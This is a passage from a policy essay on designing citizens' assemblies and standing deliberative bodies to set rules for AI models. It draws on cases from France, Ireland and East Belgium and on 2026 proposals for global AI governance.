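Courant argues that Macron should have committed from the start to a referendum on the whole report. British Columbia made this commitment to its citizens' assembly. A guaranteed referendum stops the sponsor from quietly discarding the recommendation, although a high threshold, such as British Columbia's 60%, can still make approval difficult.

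The public can refuse too, as voters did in more than half of the cases Webb reviewed. Members may find this easier to accept than rejection by a minister who had promised to agree. But voters don't have to give reasons, and a referendum suits one clear proposal better than a set of 149. The French members chose not to send most of their proposals to a referendum, which some later regretted. Courant says studies suggest the public would have approved almost all of them.

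Ireland has combined referendums with a duty to reply. When it set up its Convention on the Constitution in 2012, the government promised to respond to each recommendation within four months and to give a date for a referendum if it agreed to change the constitution. It missed the deadline for several of the convention's nine reports. In 2015 it put two proposals to voters, who approved same-sex marriage and overwhelmingly rejected a lower minimum age for presidents.

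After the later Citizens' Assembly reported on abortion, a parliamentary committee held public hearings on its recommendations. The assembly had favoured access without restriction, though its members differed on how late in pregnancy this should apply, and the committee settled on 12 weeks. The committee could depart from the assembly's advice, but only in public, so both opponents and supporters could see before the referendum why it had chosen that limit.

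The German-speaking part of Belgium, a region of about 80,000 people, made the duty to reply permanent in 2019. A Citizens' Council of 24, most of them former assembly members, chooses the subjects for new assemblies of 25 to 50 people selected by lottery. Subjects have included care for the elderly, inclusive education and housing. When an assembly finishes, its members discuss the recommendations in public with members of parliament and the responsible minister. The politicians must state which recommendations they will carry out and give reasons for refusing the others. A later public meeting reviews what they have done.

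In East Belgium, the Citizens' Council follows up on recommendations after the assembly ends. France had no equivalent, so Forteza's question could lapse if she lost her seat in parliament. The Council can pursue a late reply, and politicians know they will meet its members again. But parliament may still refuse every recommendation, and one small region can't show how far the duty to respond increases uptake, especially since a parliament that volunteers to explain itself was probably already more willing than most to listen.

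The same difficulty affects most evidence on assemblies. Pope (2026), in *Why isn't everyone doing this?*, reports on a July webinar where researchers and organisers reviewed what more than a thousand assemblies had changed. They thought assemblies rarely changed policy quickly, and that success depended mostly on the choice of topic and the involvement of decision-makers. Organisers now also judge an assembly by whether the authorities promise beforehand to consider its proposals and respond openly. If authorities promise this mainly on topics where they already want advice, the assemblies that receive a promise will have better results even if the promise itself has no effect.

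Shelly Kuhl, a member of the 2026 assembly in Lexington, Kentucky, told the webinar that politicians should commit to listening, but that change might take several assemblies. Her assembly recommended raising city councillors' part-time pay to the average full-time wage, and by August the proposal had cleared the first council votes it needed to reach the autumn ballot. Kuhl had argued strongly against it and lost, yet she remained enthusiastic because people had heard her out and no one held her opinion against her. The French members, by contrast, had won their votes but could not accept what the government did next.

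### When a sponsor may refuse

A sponsor has good reason to keep the final decision, because it answers for the consequences in a way that its advisers don't. The Next Web reports at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths, and the families are suing OpenAI, not its well-being council. If the council could have ordered the company to launch or cancel a product, it would have been making decisions for which OpenAI was held responsible.

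The sponsor may also know things the body doesn't. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 study who favoured allowing erotica for adults could not have known that engineers would struggle to keep illegal scenarios out of it, so OpenAI was right not to treat their preference as an instruction. A citizens' assembly might recommend that a model keep every conversation confidential without knowing that a court can order the company to hand some of them over.

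But information that only the sponsor has can support the advisers just as easily. When OpenAI told the council it was going ahead, any data it had on how often its system mistook minors for adults would have helped the members' case. If OpenAI had been required to publish its reasons, it would have had to explain how many minors it expected to let through and why that number was acceptable. A sponsor that can refuse advice on the basis of undisclosed facts can use only the facts that suit it.

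An elected government has an additional defence that a company lacks. French voters could judge Macron's treatment of the convention at the next election. He also had some grounds for reconsidering its proposals. Fabre, Apouey and colleagues (2021) found that many people in France thought the convention was unrepresentative. Courant, who observed the meetings, objects that members worked in separate groups, so most of them voted on measures they had not examined themselves. *Deliberating on Climate Action*, another study by observers, describes a strong push for consensus that left little room for dissent. Ministers therefore couldn't tell from the members' large majorities which proposals the wider public might resist.

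These faults would justify sending a proposal back to the members with questions, and perhaps refusing it. They don't excuse the promise, because Macron's government set up the convention and could have foreseen wanting to change some of the results. He could instead have promised a reasoned answer to every proposal and kept his word.

A company's users can't vote out its executives, so they depend more heavily on the reasons it gives. The most useful reasons are specific enough for someone to prove them wrong. OpenAI's reason for refusing to allow more personally tailored political content is that specific, because a critic could dispute the size of the risk or propose a limit that would reduce it. Altman's principle of treating adults like adults only partly answers the well-being council. It is a serious reply to the concern about emotional dependence, since adults may choose to take risks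 with their own feelings, but it doesn't apply to children whom the system mistakes for adults.

Publishing reasons has drawbacks for the sponsor. If a company explains in writing why it overrode a safety warning, a future plaintiff can use the explanation in court, so its lawyers may advise it to say little or to stop asking for written advice. The company may also have to keep some reasons secret for a time, for instance when a proposed feature would expose a security flaw that it hasn't yet fixed. It can still tell the members that security is the reason and give a date for a full explanation. They can reasonably accept this once or twice, but they will have grounds for suspicion if the company cites security every time it rejects a recommendation.

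## Putting the parts together: a design for a durable body

Assemblies, councils and collective constitutions have different weak points. The table compares them as sponsors usually run them.

| | Citizens' assembly | Multistakeholder council | Collective constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom critics can object to | The organisers, the chair and the witnesses | Every member, and whoever chose them | The people who moderate statements and set the cutoff |
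| What exit costs the body | Little, if members leave one at a time and alternates are ready | Possibly everything, if others follow | Little, because votes already cast still count |
| Who holds a veto | Nobody under majority rule; just over a fifth of members under an 80% rule | Anyone whose departure or anger would hurt the sponsor | The moderators, and any large opinion group |
| Where dissent appears | In vote totals, and sometimes in a minority section | In resignation letters and the press | In the voting data, but not in the final text |
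| What the sponsor owes in return | Sometimes a public reply | Usually no more than a hearing | Usually nothing |

A sponsor can combine features of all three, for example in a standing body that writes rules for a single, widely used AI model. Nobody has built such a body, so the numbers below are starting points for a trial.

### Members, witnesses and conduct

The body would have 120 voting members, chosen by stratified lottery with quotas on attitudes to AI as well as on age, sex and education. Experts, company staff and campaigners would appear as witnesses without a vote. A witness whom some members found offensive would speak for an hour and leave. The drawback is that the people who know most about the model could not vote on its rules or fix a badly drafted one. People would also argue about who testifies instead of who is appointed, so members on each side of a question should call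 some of the witnesses themselves.

Organisers would publish the rules on eligibility and conduct before the draw, when nobody could know which members the rules would help. Anyone working for a group that campaigns on an issue on the agenda would be ineligible, as in Ireland. Members could argue for any policy but could not insult a colleague or demand that she justify her identity. A panel of three outsiders, whom the sponsor could not dismiss, would hear complaints and could warn, suspend or remove a member.

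These conduct rules would make some sincere opinions harder to express. A member who believes that same-sex marriages are invalid could argue against a rule that treats them as valid, but he could not tell a fellow member in a same-sex marriage that she isn't really married.

### The vote

A proposal would need the support of two thirds of all members (80 of 120) and at least half of each opinion group. Organisers would identify the groups using a confidential questionnaire that members answer before they know which proposals are coming, and would ignore any group with fewer than 18 members.

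With two groups of 84 and 36, nineteen members of the smaller group could block a proposal, while the two-thirds rule alone would require 41 objectors. Letting the smaller group block proposals protects a broad minority, but it also favours the company's existing rule. The body would therefore need a fallback. If no option passed, the company would have to compare each option's support in the group that liked it least, and use the option with the highest support on that measure for one year.

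High thresholds may block fewer proposals than expected. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) cites research on earlier assemblies in which 90% of proposed policies won more than 70% support. But members usually vote after weeks of drafting, which removes proposals likely to fail, and the 10% that fell short may include the questions people care about most.

Small, scattered minorities, such as transgender members, would need a separate safeguard. For decisions about personal data, Kyi and colleagues suggest separate assemblies for groups whose concerns differ from the general population's. The body could similarly let such a group's panel send a rule back once, with written reasons, after which the rule would need 80% support (96 votes). Somebody would have to decide which groups get a panel, and religious parents might reasonably ask for one too.

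### Turnover and dissent

Members would serve for 18 months, and organisers would replace 40 of them every six months, so at least 80 would always have some experience. Nobody could replace the whole body at once. But more members drop out over a longer term. If 3% leave each month, the organisers will have to replace 17% of an intake over six months and 42% over eighteen. Lobbyists would also have more time to get to know the members.

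Alternates would attend from the start, and when a member left, an alternate from the same opinion group would take the seat. A view could then stay represented even if the members who held it walked out. The organisers would have to pay some alternates who never vote.

Any twelve members could publish a dissent alongside a rule they had opposed, but the rule would still specify what the model should do. A reluctant sponsor might use a dissent as a reason to refuse, so the sponsor's reply would also have to address the majority's reasons.

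### Money and the duty to reply

The sponsor would pay five years' costs into an independent trust at the start. It would also sign a contract to adopt each rule within 90 days or publish a specific reason for refusing. If the sponsor did neither, a regulator or consumer group named in the contract could sue. The sponsor could change the terms only with the trust's agreement.

Few sponsors have accepted anything so firm. *From Projects to Permanence* (MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues, 2026) reports that there have been more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies worldwide, but only around 25 are permanent institutions. It recommends establishing assemblies in law or binding policy, and building support across parties before starting. In Central Oregon, the organisers of a first assembly set up a non-profit to make the practice permanent, and a non-partisan public body that already runs regional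 services now sponsors it. The non-profit has scheduled the next assembly to start in December 2026. It used Polis to choose the subject, which is how to manage the effects of AI.

Several sponsors are safer than one. If a single sponsor has a 20% chance each year of wanting to stop, a body that depends on it has a 33% chance of lasting five years (0.8^5). With three such sponsors who must all agree to close the body, the chance rises to 96% (0.992^5). This assumes that the sponsors change their minds independently, but AI companies face similar investors and the same governments.

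An arrangement that the companies jointly control is weaker still. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate safety testing and incident reports. They say they modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the brokers' system works only because a federal agency oversees it, and that the new authority has no such overseer.

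A company might find a strict contract easier to sign in stages, starting with a duty to reply and later making the body's decisions binding on a few subjects. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers "Democracy Levels", milestones that outsiders can use to judge how far an organisation has gone. A more radical idea is to give the public a role in governing the company. According to Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested adding a global citizens' assembly to OpenAI's appointed board, or replacing the appointed members with one. The assembly could then act without waiting for the company to reply, but its members would share responsibility for whatever the company did.

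### A petition against one member

Suppose a company sets up this body to write rules on how its chatbot discusses gender identity. After the draw, a journalist finds that one member, Ruth, has spent years posting against transgender rights. Two thousand employees petition for her removal, much as Google's staff did in 2019.

The outside panel first checks whether Ruth works for a campaign group. If she does, she has to leave. If she has only expressed opinions, she stays, and executives can truthfully tell staff that they have no power to remove her. The employees can send the panel evidence or ask to appear as witnesses.

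At the second meeting, Ruth tells a transgender member that he is deluded. The panel warns her, then removes her when she repeats the remark. An alternate from the same opinion group takes her seat, so people who share her politics lose no votes. Some of them will still claim, unfairly, that the body silenced their view.

The members then vote on whether the chatbot should use the name and pronouns a user asks for. In the larger group, 78 of 84 agree, as do 20 of the 36 in the smaller group. The rule passes 98 to 22, and some of the opponents publish a dissent.

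The next question is what the chatbot should do when a user calls a transgender woman a man. The members vote on three options:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | All members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the user this is wrong | 72 of 84 (86%) | 11 of 36 (31%) | 83 of 120 (69%) |
| Say nothing about it | 25 of 84 (30%) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 54 of 120 (45%) |
| Explain that people disagree, and why | 52 of 84 (62%) | 21 of 36 (58%) | 73 of 120 (61%) |

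None of the options passes. Correcting the user has enough votes overall but too few in the smaller group, while explaining the disagreement has enough in each group but is seven votes short overall. Under the fallback, the chatbot explains the disagreement for a year, because that option's lowest support in either group, 58%, is higher than any other option's.

The transgender panel might object that this treats their members' identity as open to debate. Sending the option back would not help much, because the chatbot has to do something when the subject comes up. The company would print the panel's objection beside the temporary rule. The design can deal with Ruth's conduct and the demand to remove her for her opinions, but it cannot guarantee an outcome that the people most affected can accept.

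### What could still end the body

The company could still withdraw, because its executives could ignore the rules and accept the consequences in court. If breaking the contract would cost $50 million and a strike by engineers would cost $200 million, the company would have more reason to satisfy the engineers than to honor the contract. The trust would then keep paying for meetings, but nobody would use the rules they produced.

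Ruth's supporters could organise a boycott. Suppose 30% of the public share her view and 3% of people normally accept an invitation. Among 10,000 people invited, about 90 who share her view would volunteer for 36 seats. If a campaign persuaded nine in ten of them to refuse, only nine would remain. Organisers could invite 40,000 people to find 36, but they would have to seat all 36 instead of choosing by lottery, and those members would be people who had defied their own side. The body should set a minimum in advance, below which it would pause, or at least stop claiming to represent the public. A minimum gives boycotters a target, but without one the body might carry on with only one side represented.

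Opponents could also manipulate the opinion groups. A campaign that knew how organisers sorted members could coach eighteen of them to give the same unusual answers to the questionnaire. Those eighteen would form their own group, and any ten of them could then block any rule. A lottery makes this difficult, because the campaign can't choose the members and would have to find them first. It would be much easier in an online vote open to everyone. David Altman's *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) describes advocacy groups that already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. To make coaching harder, organisers could keep the questions secret and vary them between intakes, but outsiders would then find it harder to check how the groups arose.

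### A global consultation in three tiers

Several proposals from 2026 are much more ambitious than a body for one company. In August, Landemore proposed writing a global constitution for AI in three tiers:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what the technology should and should not do. Models turn the answers into a minimal draft within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and revise it.
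3. Local and national assemblies take up the main questions, ideally alongside referendums, and a global assembly convened by the United Nations approves, amends or replaces the text.

If AI develops faster than expected, the world would at least have the first draft. As in a collective constitution, participants cannot object to a colleague, but they can object to the models that summarise their answers. Landemore herself cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. If 100 million people took part, an objection shared by a million would appear in only 1% of the answers, and a summary could easily omit it.

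She would publish results by region so that real differences remain visible. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* usefully adds that people must be able to trace a summary back to what participants said and to contest it. The second tier would help too, since participants could correct the models' reasons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expects AI summaries to let tens of thousands of people take part while talking in small groups.

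The plan is weakest on what it obliges its sponsors to do. Landemore compares the final text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She expects that countries that refuse to take part would risk losing access to joint safety research and computing power. That threat might work on a small country, but it is less likely to work on the United States, whose companies control much of the computing power and whose government has already voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI.

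### An assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI models, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, quickly agreed. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, explains why agreement among executives isn't enough. It compares the race to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each hunter would prefer a share of the stag, but anyone who doubts the others will chase a hare instead.

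Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 6, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. A company should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all its rivals will. If it has five rivals, each independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all of them will is 59% (0.9^5), so it keeps racing. If each were 95% likely, the chance would be 77%, and the company would slow down.

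Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and governments need assurance about one another more than they need a world authority to coerce them. This requires inspections and a witness that every side trusts. Outside evaluators who are invited by a company and judge it by its own thresholds would not reassure its rivals. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

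Such independence would prevent a sponsor from closing the assembly to calm its own staff. It would also mean that governments and companies didn't have to respond to the assembly unless they had first signed a commitment to do so. The United States and China would each keep an informal veto, because either could continue racing to develop AI.

The American veto looks likely. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Trump rejected a slowdown anyway, and Austin reports that he threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried one. An assembly that only confirmed what the public wants would probably not change his mind. It could do more by giving rivals a shared account of what inspectors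 had found.

### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Another proposal would connect many small assemblies rather than create a single large one. Researchers and campaigners launched it on 6 July 2026, as the UN opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes three parts: public involvement in global meetings, community assemblies, and a "docking point" that links the two.

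With many assemblies, a dispute over one member can damage only one assembly, and a boycott in one country leaves the rest working. Assemblies can also disagree openly in their local reports. The risk lies in condensing hundreds of these reports into a message short enough for diplomats to use. Whoever does this will have as much power as the moderators of a collective constitution, so critics will want to know who they are and how to challenge them.

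The organisers' first requests to the UN are modest, because governments could agree to them without promising to follow any advice. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes asking the scientific panel to address gaps in the evidence on public attitudes, and inviting assemblies around the world to discuss the Dialogue's themes. The white paper *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) also proposes that practitioners collect good evidence that local assemblies can share. By September, the Citizens' Track on AI campaign was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies and relying on an interim secretariat, so it is too early to judge how well the link would work.

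### Assemblies that can refuse consent

The most detailed proposal concerns personal data. Kyi and colleagues want assemblies to replace the pop-up notices that ask each internet user for permission. A company or regulator would submit a request, for example to train an image generator on photographs people had uploaded years earlier. Assembly members chosen by lottery would hear from the company and independent experts, then accept the request, accept it with conditions, or refuse it. A decision would need at least 75% support to go forward.

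Conditional approval is a useful addition to a yes-or-no vote because an objector can ask for a condition instead of blocking everything. In an imagined case about improving websites, the members allow companies to collect data on how people use a site but don't allow them to use that data for experiments involving advertisements. In a case about photographs, the members refuse altogether.

The proposal also handles sponsorship well, because a data protection authority could run the assembly rather than the company that wanted the data. Regulators and companies that departed from a recommendation would have to explain why and consider holding another assembly.

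Letting a company ask again creates a problem, however. Kyi and colleagues recommend choosing new members each time so that an earlier assembly can't influence the next. Suppose each new assembly has a 25% chance of agreeing to a request that most would refuse. A company that asks four times then has a 68% chance of getting at least one yes (1 − 0.75^4). After a refusal, the company would have to submit an updated proposal, which helps only if the authority rejects trivial changes. A waiting period of a year or two would help more but would delay some harmless projects.

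Nobody has yet held a consent assembly. The researchers developed the idea through imagined cases and asked an outside expert whether the cases were realistic, so the smooth discussions in them are illustrations, not results.

### Should some values be kept from a vote?

Critics of a permanent body can argue that basic rights exist to protect people from majorities, and that a vote can't make a moral claim true. For example, a rule allowing an AI model to demean a religious minority should not become acceptable just because 80 of 120 people like it.

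The second point is right, but a company still has to decide how its model behaves while people disagree about what is true. The first is a good reason to limit the agenda. The founding contract could bar any rule that breaches existing human rights law and let a court or an independent panel strike down any that does. People would still disagree about what those rights require, as they do about gender identity, and judges might rule on cases that the members thought were theirs to decide. A question removed from the members' agenda still needs an answer, and without limits written in public, the company's employees will decide it.

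### Can an assembly keep up?

A large citizens' assembly meets for around 20 days, usually spread over several months. In that time, a company might release a new model and discover a dangerous fault in it. An assembly is also the wrong group to diagnose the fault, because diagnosis requires specialists and sometimes secret information.

A standing body can do its slow work before and after an emergency. It could decide in advance which risks justify switching off a feature, let the company act within those limits, and then check whether it kept to them. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes several citizens' juries working in parallel on subjects such as safety and jobs, with another to resolve conflicts between them. The juries could reconvene quickly because organisers would not have to recruit them again.

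A small panel can decide quickly, but it may not reflect the views of the full body. Suppose 60% of the 120 members would support a temporary rule, and the organisers draw fifteen members at random to decide on it within a week. There is about a one-in-five chance that most of the panel will oppose the rule. The panel's decisions should therefore lapse unless the full body confirms them.

### Which public?

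Unlike a national service, a model with a billion users has no obvious public for a deliberative body to represent. If a global assembly divided 100 seats by population, India and China would each have about 17 or 18, the United States four, and most countries none. If every country had one seat, Luxembourg would have as many as India. Whichever method is used, people who expect to lose under it can call it unfair, much as Dutch and French speakers disagreed about seats in Belgium.

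The lack of a shared public also matters after the meeting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should focus less on lotteries and deliberation, and more on enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Members of a global assembly would go home to different political parties and newspapers, and few of their neighbours would feel bound by what they had agreed.

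Supporters can point to working examples of deliberation across borders. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* notes that European institutions have held ten panels, which together brought in about 2,000 citizens. The European Union has a common parliament and courts, though, so its panels are only a partial precedent. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes efforts to set up a permanent global assembly, which would begin with climate change.

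A sponsor can avoid much of the difficulty by asking narrower questions. French users could decide how a model discusses French elections, and a school district could set rules for its tutoring system. A global body would then need to settle only what affects everyone, such as whether a model may help someone build a biological weapon. Disagreement over who gets seats would matter less on that question, because few people anywhere want a model to give that help.

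### Can a body last too long?

Features that stop a sponsor from closing a body it finds annoying also protect a body that works badly. Lobbyists might capture the members, or the staff might steer each new group of members towards the same conclusions. The political scientist Yanina Welp (2026), in *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism*, argues that citizens' assemblies are not a way to restore trust or stop populism. If she is right, a permanent assembly with five years of funding already in hand could become one more institution that many people distrust.

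The sponsor's right to refuse limits the damage a bad body can do. Such a body could waste money and embarrass the company, but it could not force a harmful rule on users, provided the company was willing to give its reasons for refusing in public. This protection would be weaker on any subject where the company had agreed to be bound by the body's decisions.

The contract should also include an end date. Every five years, organisers could draw a new group by lottery, excluding current and former members, to hear from the sponsor, the staff and the body's critics. The body would close unless a majority of this group voted to renew it. A sponsor could use the review to campaign against a body that had held it to account, and would have more money to campaign than the members had to defend the body. But the sponsor would still have to make its case in public and persuade people it hadn't chosen.
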